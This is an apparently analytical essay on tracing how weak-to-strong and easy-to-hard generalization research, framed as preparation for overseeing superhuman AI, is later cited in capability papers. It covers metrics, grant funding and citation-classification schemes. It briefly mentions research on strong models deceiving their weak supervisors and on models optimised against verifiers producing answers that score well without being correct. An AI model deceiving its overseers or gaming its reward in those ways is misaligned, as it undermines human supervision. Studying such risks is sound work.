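# Tracing citations of safety-framed weak-to-strong research into capability papers

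## Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard research, and why its later use is in question

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model trains on labels from a less capable model and outperforms that model. OpenAI introduced the topic in December 2023 as part of its work on controlling future AI systems that outperform people. In the related easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains with supervision only on easy tasks and then performs well on hard ones. Researchers in both areas presented their work as preparation for overseeing systems that people cannot check. However, they report success as a rise in accuracy, which is also useful to people who care only about building better models. This raises the question of how much this safety-framed research has contributed to capability research. Tracing the later papers that cite the original work is one way to investigate this, but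 no published study appears to have done so.

The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Chatbots learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably say whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

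Proposed remedies include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and methods that split a large task into parts small enough for a person to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups weak-to-strong generalization with these methods. Burns and colleagues distinguish it from scalable oversight. In their account, scalable oversight improves human supervision, while weak-to-strong research accepts poor supervision and tries to get a model that outperforms its supervisor. The field remains largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

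### A small model in place of the human

The most important experiment would have people supervise a system far more capable than themselves, but nobody can run it yet. Burns and colleagues instead used a small language model to stand in for the human and a large one to stand in for the superhuman system. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each task, the researchers took the following steps.

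1. They fine-tuned a small model (that is, trained it further) on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They had the weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples. Some of these labels were wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a large model on the weak labels, without showing it the correct ones. This model is the strong student.
4. They fine-tuned the same large model separately on correct labels. Its score serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task.

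A student model that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy its mistakes and get the same score. The argument for expecting a higher score is that pretraining may have already taught the large model most of what the task requires, in which case the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

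PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling. If the scores are instead 80, 85 and 90, PGR is still 0.5, although the student has gained only 5 points over its supervisor. PGR therefore measures how well weak labels substitute for correct ones, but it indicates rather little about how good the resulting model is. In both examples, anyone who already had correct labels would get a better model by training on them.

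### What the experiment found

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 popular datasets, covering commonsense reasoning, ethics, sentiment and other areas, into yes-or-no questions. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. PGR exceeded 20% even with very weak supervisors and often exceeded 50% for the largest students.

A change to the training objective raised these figures a good deal. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the weak label, including when the label is wrong. The researchers added a second term, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss:

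Loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own prediction rounded to yes or no)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for putting low probability on the target. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, so the student increasingly trains towards its own answer where that conflicts with the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, placed the resulting model's typical performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The rounding step limits how directly other work can reuse the method. It uses prior knowledge of how many answers should be "yes", which Burns and colleagues say is practical only for classification with few classes,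 so it does not carry over to free text.

Results were more mixed on chess puzzles from lichess.org, where the models had to predict the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some students did worse than the same large model with no puzzle training. Bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises the next, helped on chess but gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

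Reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers human raters prefer, is the part of the experiment that most resembles alignment work. The 2023 results were worst on this task and best on ordinary benchmarks. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap in reward modelling and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, ignoring the raters' preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

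Burns and colleagues report that none of their methods worked in every setting, and they describe the methods as proofs of concept that they do not recommend deploying. They also found that strong students overfit to weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then began to fall within a single pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 theoretical paper, reaches a compatible conclusion. It derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main constraints come from the weak model and the training objective, and that too much training on weak labels does harm.

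The researchers worried most about two differences between their experiment and the real problem. One is that a superhuman system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas a large model in 2023 had some trouble reproducing a small model's errors. To test how much this matters, they put the supervisor's label in the prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the main results depend on the student being bad at imitating its supervisor.

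The other worry is that GPT-4's pretraining text already contained human-level answers to many of these tasks, which may have made them artificially easy to elicit. The team partly checked this with images. They used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to train a classifier built on DINO, a vision model pretrained without classification labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore happen without this kind of leakage, at least in image classification.

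### Reliable labels that run out

In the easy-to-hard setting, people label the easy problems correctly, but the hard ones come only as questions, without labels. The model has to apply what it learned from the easy problems to the hard ones. This differs from the weak-to-strong setting, where the hard examples have labels but some of them are wrong.

Training on easy problems does not automatically improve performance on hard ones. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as models without puzzle training, or slightly worse.

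Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, rely instead on a verifier, also called a reward model, which is trained to score candidate answers. They reason that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a verifier trained on easy problems may still give useful scores on hard ones. Some verifiers score only the final answer, while others score each step of the working, which researchers call process-based feedback.

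There are two main ways to use a verifier. One is best-of-n selection, in which the answering model writes n answers to the same question, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model solves a problem on one try in five. Ten independent tries would include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time. A perfect verifier would therefore raise the success rate from 20% to about 89%, while one no better than chance would leave it at 20%. The answering model does not change, but the system uses the computing time for ten answers instead of one.

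Reinforcement learning against a verifier does change the answering model. The model writes answers, the verifier's scores act as rewards, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model then keeps the improvement without needing repeated sampling. But training may also favour answers that score well without being correct. Burns and colleagues did not test their reward models under reinforcement learning, and they list robustness to this kind of optimisation as an open question.

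### One result, two uses

A verifier that stays accurate on problems harder than the labeled ones it was trained on could help people supervise a system whose solutions they cannot follow. It could also raise a model's mathematics score while reducing the need for expensive labels. Researchers would run the same experiment and report the same number for either purpose.

The overlap begins with the 2023 paper itself, which is subtitled "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision". Its examples of capabilities to elicit from superhuman models include honesty and the detection of security flaws in code, but the training procedure is not limited to those. The paper also lists as an advantage that success would be "practically useful" before superhuman models exist. An appendix treats present usefulness as one possible sign that the research is on the right track, but warns that alignment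 research often fails by putting such usefulness ahead of resemblance to the future problem. Some practical uptake was therefore part of the plan, and finding that capability researchers use these methods would not by itself show that something had gone wrong. OpenAI also encouraged other researchers to build on the work by releasing its code and announcing a $10 million grants programme, the Superalignment Fast Grants.

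Later papers often state both aims together. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the weak-to-strong problem as how to "align and improve" strong models with weak supervisors. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), a general textbook, mentions the future need to supervise systems smarter than people, but defines the problem as using smaller models to improve the training of larger ones. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes critiques that guide a stronger one. The paper calls this scalable oversight, and its evidence from training consists of gains on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

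A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI ability that safety research produces as a side effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks authors to check their own work for such gains, and treats a clear externality as some, though not decisive, evidence that a project fails to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Its list of general abilities includes classification, reasoning and the execution of clear instructions, and many weak-to-strong results would count as gains in these. Some safety researchers have declared externalities in their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialized human feedback, says that the project did not directly advance capabilities on any applied task, but that better reward modelling might lead to further capability gains in advanced systems.

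The size of the externality depends partly on how weak supervision compares with training on correct labels. While PGR stays below 1, weak supervision yields a worse model than correct labels would, so it helps a capability researcher only when correct labels are scarce or missing. A method that beats this supposed ceiling could also help when correct labels are plentiful. Sun and colleagues decided against a PGR-style measure because models trained only on easier problems sometimes outperformed models trained on the full range.

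A higher benchmark score in a citing paper is weak evidence about whether the paper borrowed a method for safety or for capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that scores on scalable oversight evaluations correlate highly with general capabilities and with computing power, and that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback and better mathematics performance. The correlation does not prove that oversight research causes capability gains, since a better model may simply score higher on everything.

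## Which papers to trace, and how grant funding is identified

A trace starts with seed papers and then follows the papers that cite them. There is no official list of weak-to-strong papers to choose from. Some of the work comes from OpenAI, some from university groups with safety grants, and some from people with neither connection who gave the same reasons for doing it. The choice of seed papers partly determines how much use in capability research the trace finds.

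### Motive, funder and team

A rule could select seed papers by the authors' stated motive, funder or team. Motive is the vaguest of these, but it becomes manageable if the rule specifies where to look for it. One workable rule requires a safety-framed seed paper to study weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard generalization. The abstract or introduction of its first public version must also give the supervision of AI systems that people cannot reliably check as a reason for the work. Two people can apply this rule separately and compare their lists.

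The paper by Burns and colleagues clearly qualifies as safety-framed. Its alignment appendix presents weak-to-strong techniques as part of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever's plan for aligning the first model that can automate machine learning and alignment research. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* also qualifies. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it as a follow-up to OpenAI's research on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than people.

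*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) also qualifies under the rule. It presents its experiments as an analogy for superalignment, but it also reports that weak supervision improved the mathematical reasoning of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. This capability result does not disqualify the paper, because excluding papers with such results would remove much of what the trace is supposed to measure.

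Readers will still disagree about some cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) examines which kinds of training data produce weak-to-strong generalization, and its related work section calls superalignment a "particularly interesting application". The paper doesn't qualify under this rule because it would need to state more clearly, in its abstract or introduction, that superalignment is a reason for the work and not just an application.

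Selecting papers by whether they had a dedicated AI safety funder would give a very different set. It would exclude the paper that started the field, because Burns and colleagues worked inside OpenAI and needed no grant. It would also exclude *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which investigates whether strong models may deceive their weak supervisors. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Beijing Nova Program funded that paper, and neither is dedicated to AI safety. Without a condition on subject, this rule would also include AI governance work unrelated to weak supervision.

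Selecting papers by team keeps the OpenAI paper but excludes most of the rest. Several of its authors, including Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and Jan Leike, also contributed to OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment Fast Grants, so the link to a safety team is clear. Sun and colleagues worked at universities and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the other main easy-to-hard paper, came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Selecting by motive would include all three papers, while selecting by Fast Grant funding would include only Sun and colleagues, and selecting by membership of OpenAI's safety team would include only Burns and colleagues.

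Motive is therefore a better test for including a paper than funder or team. Funder and team are still worth recording for each paper, to check afterwards whether grant-funded papers have a different later history. It also helps to start from a few early papers. Follow-ups such as the one by Sang and colleagues cite the paper by Burns and colleagues, so a long list of starting papers would contain many that also cite others on the list, and the same use could be counted twice. The papers by Burns (December 2023), Hase (January 2024) and Sun (March 2024) avoid most of this problem.

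### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for technical research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

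The announcement listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its research directions, followed by interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), scalable oversight, honesty, adversarial robustness, evaluations, and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer). A grant from this programme therefore does not by itself indicate that a paper concerns weak supervision. The programme was also open to applicants with no experience of alignment research, so some of the money could go to people whose other work was ordinary machine learning, and a team rule would miss them.

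OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, according to *Research Highlight*, a profile of Zhiyuan Li by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). If those awards used the whole $10 million, they averaged $200,000 each.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the Fast Grants recipients. Other funders often publish theirs. Open Philanthropy named the recipients of $15.7 million in alignment funding by research direction and institution, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) links to a full list of the first 60 awardees of its Alignment Project. OpenAI named the winners of a separate call on the economic and social effects of AI, as Chalfant reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026). It seems unlikely to publish a Fast Grants list now, because it has dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched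 a safety fellowship* (2026).

Without a list, the main way to identify funding is through the acknowledgements section, where authors thank their funders. University news pages add a few more names. Together, these sources yield five awards or credits.

| Recipient or paper | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Easy-to-hard generalization in mathematics and coding | Acknowledgement |
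| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) | Technical questions in AI governance | Acknowledgement by one author |
| Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | University news |
| Yu Meng | Training on imperfect labels, and on data made by AI | University news |
| Philip Torr, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Constantin Venhoff | Interpretability of language models | University news |

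Only two of the five entries are papers, and only one of those concerns weak or limited supervision. Just one of the governance paper's many authors credits "an OpenAI Superalignment grant", alongside support from Stanford Data Science, so the paper is at most loosely an output of the programme.

The awards to Li and Arora and to Meng are closer to the subject, but only descriptions of the planned research are available for them. The University of Virginia reports that Meng received $200,000 to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, how training should adapt as knowledge changes, and how human-made training data compares with data made by AI. In the university's report, Meng speaks of going "Beyond advancing AI capabilities" to keep systems aligned, which suggests he expected the project to do both. The table cannot show what share of the money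 went to weak-to-strong work, because it covers perhaps a tenth of the awards and universities choose which grants to publicize.

### Finding grants in acknowledgements

Acknowledgements don't identify every funded paper, because OpenAI does not appear to have required grantees to mention the programme. In its answers to applicants, OpenAI asked for a brief quarterly progress email and expected grantees to publish their results or otherwise make them public, but its answer on grantees' obligations does not mention crediting the programme in papers. Many researchers thank their funders anyway, often because a university or conference requires it, but a missing credit is only weak evidence that a paper had no grant.

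A keyword search also finds papers that have no OpenAI grant. Searching acknowledgements for "superalignment" will find *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which thanks colleagues Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment" rather than for an award. A search for "OpenAI" does worse. It finds *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), which thanks the company for free API access to GPT-4o but received its research funding from other bodies, including the Flemish government, the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation. The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, is also easy to confuse with the earlier programme's Superalignment Fellowship, but the two are separate.

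A 2026 tracker of conference papers used a language model to deal with such false matches. Its makers first had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and it classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The makers could retrieve the full text of roughly 2,300 of these, and they searched the front matter and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organizations, programmes and funders. A language model then judged whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a mere mention. About 600 papers had a verified link to a name on the list.

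The makers call this a lower bound. The search finds only names on their list and covers only first-page affiliations and the first stretch of acknowledgement text, so it can miss a credit deep in an appendix. It also excludes preprints, workshop papers and papers at other conferences. Hase and colleagues published at ACL, a conference on language processing, so their paper would not be included.

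A rule that required a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder would discard roughly three quarters of the papers that a language model had judged to be about safety. The tracker found such links for about 600 of the 2,300 papers (26%), though this is a lower bound on the number with links. For 2026, it found them for 150 of 954 papers (16%). A team rule would also depend on how "team" is defined, since Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the safety papers but leads only 42 of them by the tracker's rules.

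The tracker, though, checks for funders only in papers already classified as safety research from their title and abstract. It would therefore miss a paper that used a safety grant to raise benchmark scores and whose abstract mentions nothing else, which is the kind of paper a study of capability spillovers would want to find. Searching the acknowledgements of all 55,794 papers first and classifying the matches afterwards would fix this, but it would also produce more false matches to remove.

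Searching for grant recipients by name can also turn up missing papers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) reports that the grant would fund research by Constantin Venhoff, then a doctoral student, on the internal reasoning of language models. A search for his name leads to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025). They looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to behaviors such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty, and found that adding or subtracting those directions made the behaviors more or less frequent. The subject fits the grant well, but researchers often have several projects and funding sources, so a matching name and subject only mark a paper as worth checking. This one would not be a seed paper here even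 if the grant funded it, because it does not study weak supervision.

### Sun and colleagues: one result, five funders

The paper by Sun and colleagues is the clearest case of easy-to-hard research that credits a Fast Grant, and it is a good test of how informative such a credit is. They worked with MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and used solutions only for the easy problems. They tested on a standard set of 500 problems from all five levels. Their answering models were versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters.

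They trained verifiers that score only the final answer, verifiers that score only the steps, and a combined kind, called an outcome and process reward model, that learns from both sorts of label. The combined kind gave the best results with PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps. With a second pair of datasets, MetaMath and Math-Shepherd, whose step labels were generated automatically, adding outcome examples did not significantly improve the results.

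Weighted voting worked better than best-of-n selection for choosing among answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, the verifier scores of solutions with the same final answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. With 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the test set. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning, with a single answer per problem. These scores are from early 2024 and don't indicate what current models can do.

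Most of the gain behind the 34.0% figure came from easy problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on easy MetaMath problems scored 44.1% on the easy test problems and 14.9% on the hard ones. The researchers then trained it on questions of every level with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. On the hard questions, the verifier alone supplied the reward. Easy accuracy rose to 53.8%, but hard accuracy rose only to 16.0%. The overall scores imply that the test contained about 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so reinforcement learning added about 23 correct answers on easy problems and three on hard ones.

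With PRM800K, the same procedure raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems. So the headline gain from reinforcement learning was mostly on the kind of problem for which the model had already seen solutions. The results from choosing among answers support the easy-to-hard claim better, since Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat a plain majority vote by more on harder problems. In their programming tests, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained only on introductory problems fully solved 8.0% of the test problems with one answer each and 13.0% when a verifier picked the best of 16, although at competition level this meant three problems out of 100 instead of one.

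The paper reports absolute accuracy rather than a measure like PGR, so its results are easy to compare with those of capability papers. Sun and colleagues compare their model's 34.0% with the 33.0% of the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. The difference is five problems in 500, although the earlier model had used problems of all levels and the newer model's supervision covered only easy ones.

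According to the acknowledgement, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and Microsoft's Accelerate Foundation Models Research initiative supported the work. One author also thanks a Google PhD fellowship, and another thanks the US National Science Foundation and Convergent Research. The acknowledgement gives no amounts and does not connect any funder with a particular experiment.

This makes it hard to credit the result to any one grant. If each programme counts the whole paper, any total across funders includes the same result several times. Dividing the credit equally avoids this repetition, but it assumes that every funder contributed equally, and the share depends on who counts as a funder. OpenAI's programme would get half the credit if only the two joint supporters count and a fifth if all five funders do. Nothing known about the money supports either fraction. It is safer to write that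 a paper which credits the Fast Grants reported 34.0%, without saying whether the grant led to the result.

The dates are another reason for caution. Applications were due by 18 February 2024, according to *OpenAI: Superalignment Fast Grants*, Northwestern University's notice to its researchers. OpenAI had promised replies within four weeks, so by about 17 March, and TTIC dates the award to Li and Arora to April. Sun and colleagues posted their paper in March, so unless they heard unusually early, the grant can hardly have paid for most of the experiments in the first version. It may have paid for revisions, or for follow-up work the group had already started. An acknowledgement cannot show whether a grant changed what researchers did, which would take an evaluation of the grant's effects.

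### Hase and colleagues as a comparison

Hase and colleagues asked nearly the same question two months earlier, but without verifiers. They trained models on easy problems and tested them directly on hard ones. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), compares three scores on the hard test problems:

SGR = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

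Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 68% after training on easy problems and 70% after training on hard ones. Easy training recovers 18 of the 20 points gained from hard training, so SGR is 90%. SGR differs from PGR mainly in its starting point, which is the model's own score with no examples rather than the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues found that a strong model without training on the task could already do much better than a trained weak one. PGR would then include ability the strong model already had in the gain attributed to weak supervision.

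Their experiments covered school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics questions, general-knowledge puzzles, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on human notions such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. They counted placing about ten worked examples in the prompt as a form of training. SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across several open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, though it could start to fall when the gap between easy and hard problems was large. This result is much more favourable than the one Sun and colleagues started from, in which training the answering model on easy problems often fails to carry over to hard ones. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since many of the earlier paper's questions were multiple choice and MATH problems are harder.

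The paper meets the motive rule because its abstract describes the difficulty of labelling hard data as the scalable oversight problem. Ai2's announcement, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), opens instead with the practical difficulty of collecting examples that only experts can answer. Both descriptions are fair, since the paper also shows that easy data can give better results than hard data when hard labels cost more or contain more errors. But if the rule let readers judge motive from either document, they would disagree about the same research.

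Ai2 announced the paper on 16 January 2024, a month before applications for the Fast Grants closed, so the programme cannot have funded the work in that first version. Another safety funder could still have supported it, which is another reason to include the paper because of its motive and record the funder as a separate label.

This paper is a useful comparison with Sun and colleagues because it has no verifier. Both papers find that supervision on easy problems is quite effective, but only Sun and colleagues offer a reward-model method that a capability team could adopt. If capability papers draw much more heavily on Sun and colleagues, the method is a likely reason. If they draw on both papers about equally, that would suggest the shared finding is the reason. The comparison is rough because the papers also differ in tasks, authors and publicity.

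## What a citation shows: background, comparison or use

The simplest measure of a seed paper's later use is the number of papers that cite it, which is available from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free databases of research papers. This number doesn't show how each citing paper used the seed paper. One team may have built on its method, another may have compared results with it, and a third may have listed it with a dozen others in an opening paragraph.

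In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected 522,248 papers citing any of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks, to find out how many had used a model rather than just mentioned one. Over the most recent five years, citation counts overstated use by 160%, so about 26 papers cited a model for every 10 that used one. Only 9.3% of the citing papers from 2016 to 2024 had customized a model, for example by fine-tuning it. These figures won't carry over directly to weak-to-strong research, because people can download and run a model, whereas a seed paper mostly offers ideas and results.

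Citation totals also depend on the database and the date. Trišović and colleagues note that Semantic Scholar mainly covers English-language publications and updates with a lag. When they wrote, it still held fewer papers from 2024 than from 2023. A citation total for Burns and colleagues or Sun and colleagues therefore needs the name of the database and the date the total was retrieved.

### Sorting citations by function

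A citation context is the sentences around a reference in the citing paper. Citation function is the purpose of the reference there, such as giving background, comparing results or supplying a method. A paper often mentions the same work more than once, and each mention may have a different purpose. Coders therefore label each context first and then need a rule for combining those labels into one for the whole paper.

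Researchers have listed reasons for citing since the 1960s (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, 2025). In 2006, Simone Teufel and colleagues adapted one of the early lists so that a program could learn the categories from labelled examples. Two later datasets became the usual tests for such programs. David Jurgens and colleagues published ACL-ARC in 2018, which has 1,941 labelled citations from 186 computational linguistics papers, according to *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025). Arman Cohan and colleagues published SciCite in 2019, which uses fewer categories and has about 11,000 citations from several fields.

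Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) propose a more recent scheme in *MUSES*, a study of which earlier works shape a researcher's next paper. They group three of their six categories as "generative", meaning that the citing paper builds on the cited work's ideas, framing or methods.

| Scheme | Categories |
|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | Background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, future |
| SciCite | Background information, method, results comparison |
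| Pandey and colleagues | Generative: theoretical foundation, method extension, generative motivation. Other: contrast or comparison, tool or resource, background context |
| Trišović and colleagues | Background, model usage, model customization |

The schemes define "use" differently. SciCite's method category covers any use of a method, tool, approach or dataset, so testing a model on someone's benchmark gets the same label as copying their training procedure. ACL-ARC separates using a method from extending it. Pandey and colleagues also do, but they group methods applied unchanged with software and data, outside the generative category. A study that counted only generative citations would therefore miss teams that adopted a seed paper's method exactly as published, which is the most direct kind of use. When tracing a method into capability research, it makes sense to count both unchanged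 and extended uses.

Some schemes for classifying citations don't show whether the citing paper used the cited method. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), for example, sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning, but "supporting" includes both findings that agree with the citing paper and methods that resemble its own.

### NVIDIA's data loop and the weak-to-strong paper

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of open models with 340 billion parameters. To turn the pretrained model into a chat assistant, NVIDIA trained it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Other models generated over 98% of this data, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA says its four-step procedure for improving the data was "Inspired by weak-to-strong generalization", citing Burns and colleagues.

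1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an existing open chat model, generates conversations and preference data.
2. NVIDIA trains an intermediate version of its own, better base model on this data. The resulting chat model outperforms Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
3. The new chat model generates a second set of data, which is of higher quality than the first.
4. NVIDIA trains a later version of the base model on the second set.

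NVIDIA adopted the seed paper's idea that a student can surpass its teacher. It reports that the teacher did not cap the student's performance, and writes that "we can elicit strong capabilities with weak supervision", which closely follows the seed paper's subtitle. The loop also resembles bootstrapping, which had helped Burns and colleagues only slightly on language tasks.

The procedure has less in common with the original experiment. Burns and colleagues' weak supervisor labelled examples, mostly with yes or no, while Mixtral generated whole conversations. NVIDIA also defined "weak" and "strong" by evaluation scores, regardless of size.

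More importantly, NVIDIA used sources of supervision besides the weak model. It filtered conversations with a reward model built on its own 340-billion-parameter base model and trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. For mathematics problems with known answers, it used those answers to decide which response was better. For instructions where a program could check whether a response complied, it used the program. The strong student in the 2023 experiment was trained without these additional sources.

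NVIDIA's account of the loop gives no ceiling score, so nobody can calculate a PGR from it. The first round's success is also hard to interpret, because NVIDIA's intermediate base model outperformed Mixtral's base model before either had chat training. NVIDIA attributes the improvement across rounds to both better base models and better data.

Two careful coders could easily label this citation differently. Using the ACL-ARC scheme, one might take "inspired by" literally and choose motivation, while the other might see the loop as a modified version of the original set-up and choose extends. SciCite has no category for motivation, so a coder would have to choose between method and background. Motivation seems the better label, because the citation is worded as an inspiration and the training procedure shares little with the seed paper's. The choice affects the result of a trace because it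 determines whether a count of method use includes the NVIDIA report.

### Google DeepMind's verifiers and the easy-to-hard paper

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and several universities, cites Sun and colleagues' paper twice on the same page. Most verifiers at the time produced only a score. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model whether a solution is correct and use the probability it gives to the word "Yes" as the score. In the stronger version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the researchers average the scores from 32 such checks.

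These verifiers were trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and then used on 500 competition problems from MATH. For each problem, the verifier picked the best of 32 solutions written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The share of problems solved rose from 28% to 44.6%.

One of the two citations is a comparison, and nearly any coder would label it as one. Zhang and colleagues write that Sun and colleagues showed that verifiers trained on easy MATH problems generalize to harder ones, and that their own verifier showed "much stronger generalization", from grade-school problems to competition problems. But the comparison is not on equal terms, because Sun and colleagues' verifiers are not among the four approaches that Zhang and colleagues list as baselines, and the two papers used different models to write the solutions. The claim of stronger generalization is based on the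 larger jump in difficulty between training and test.

A coder also shouldn't read the whole rise to 44.6% as an improvement over earlier verifiers. Zhang and colleagues report a fuller breakdown for another easy-to-hard test, questions on abstract algebra. Gemini answered 37.9% of them correctly alone, 50% with an ordinary scoring verifier and 53.5% with the new one. Most of that gain came from having a verifier at all.

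The other citation concerns weighted voting, which totals the verifier's scores for each final answer. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to improve their results on MATH, and they cite three papers for it, including Sun and colleagues. A coder might choose "uses", since Sun and colleagues applied the same technique. But Zhang and colleagues changed it slightly by summing only the four highest scores for each answer, so "extends" is also defensible.

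It is also unclear how much credit Sun and colleagues deserve. The other two papers in the citation date from 2022 and 2023, so the technique is older than the seed paper. Method use is the correct label for the citation, but it shows only that Zhang and colleagues used a technique found in the seed paper. They might have learned it from either of the other two papers.

The table below shows the labels a reasonable coder could give each of the three contexts.

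| Context | ACL-ARC | SciCite | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: data loop "inspired by" Burns and colleagues | Motivation or extends | Method or background | Generative motivation or method extension |
| Google DeepMind: stronger generalization than Sun and colleagues | Compares or contrasts | Results comparison | Contrast or comparison |
| Google DeepMind: weighted voting | Uses or extends | Method | Tool or resource, or method extension |

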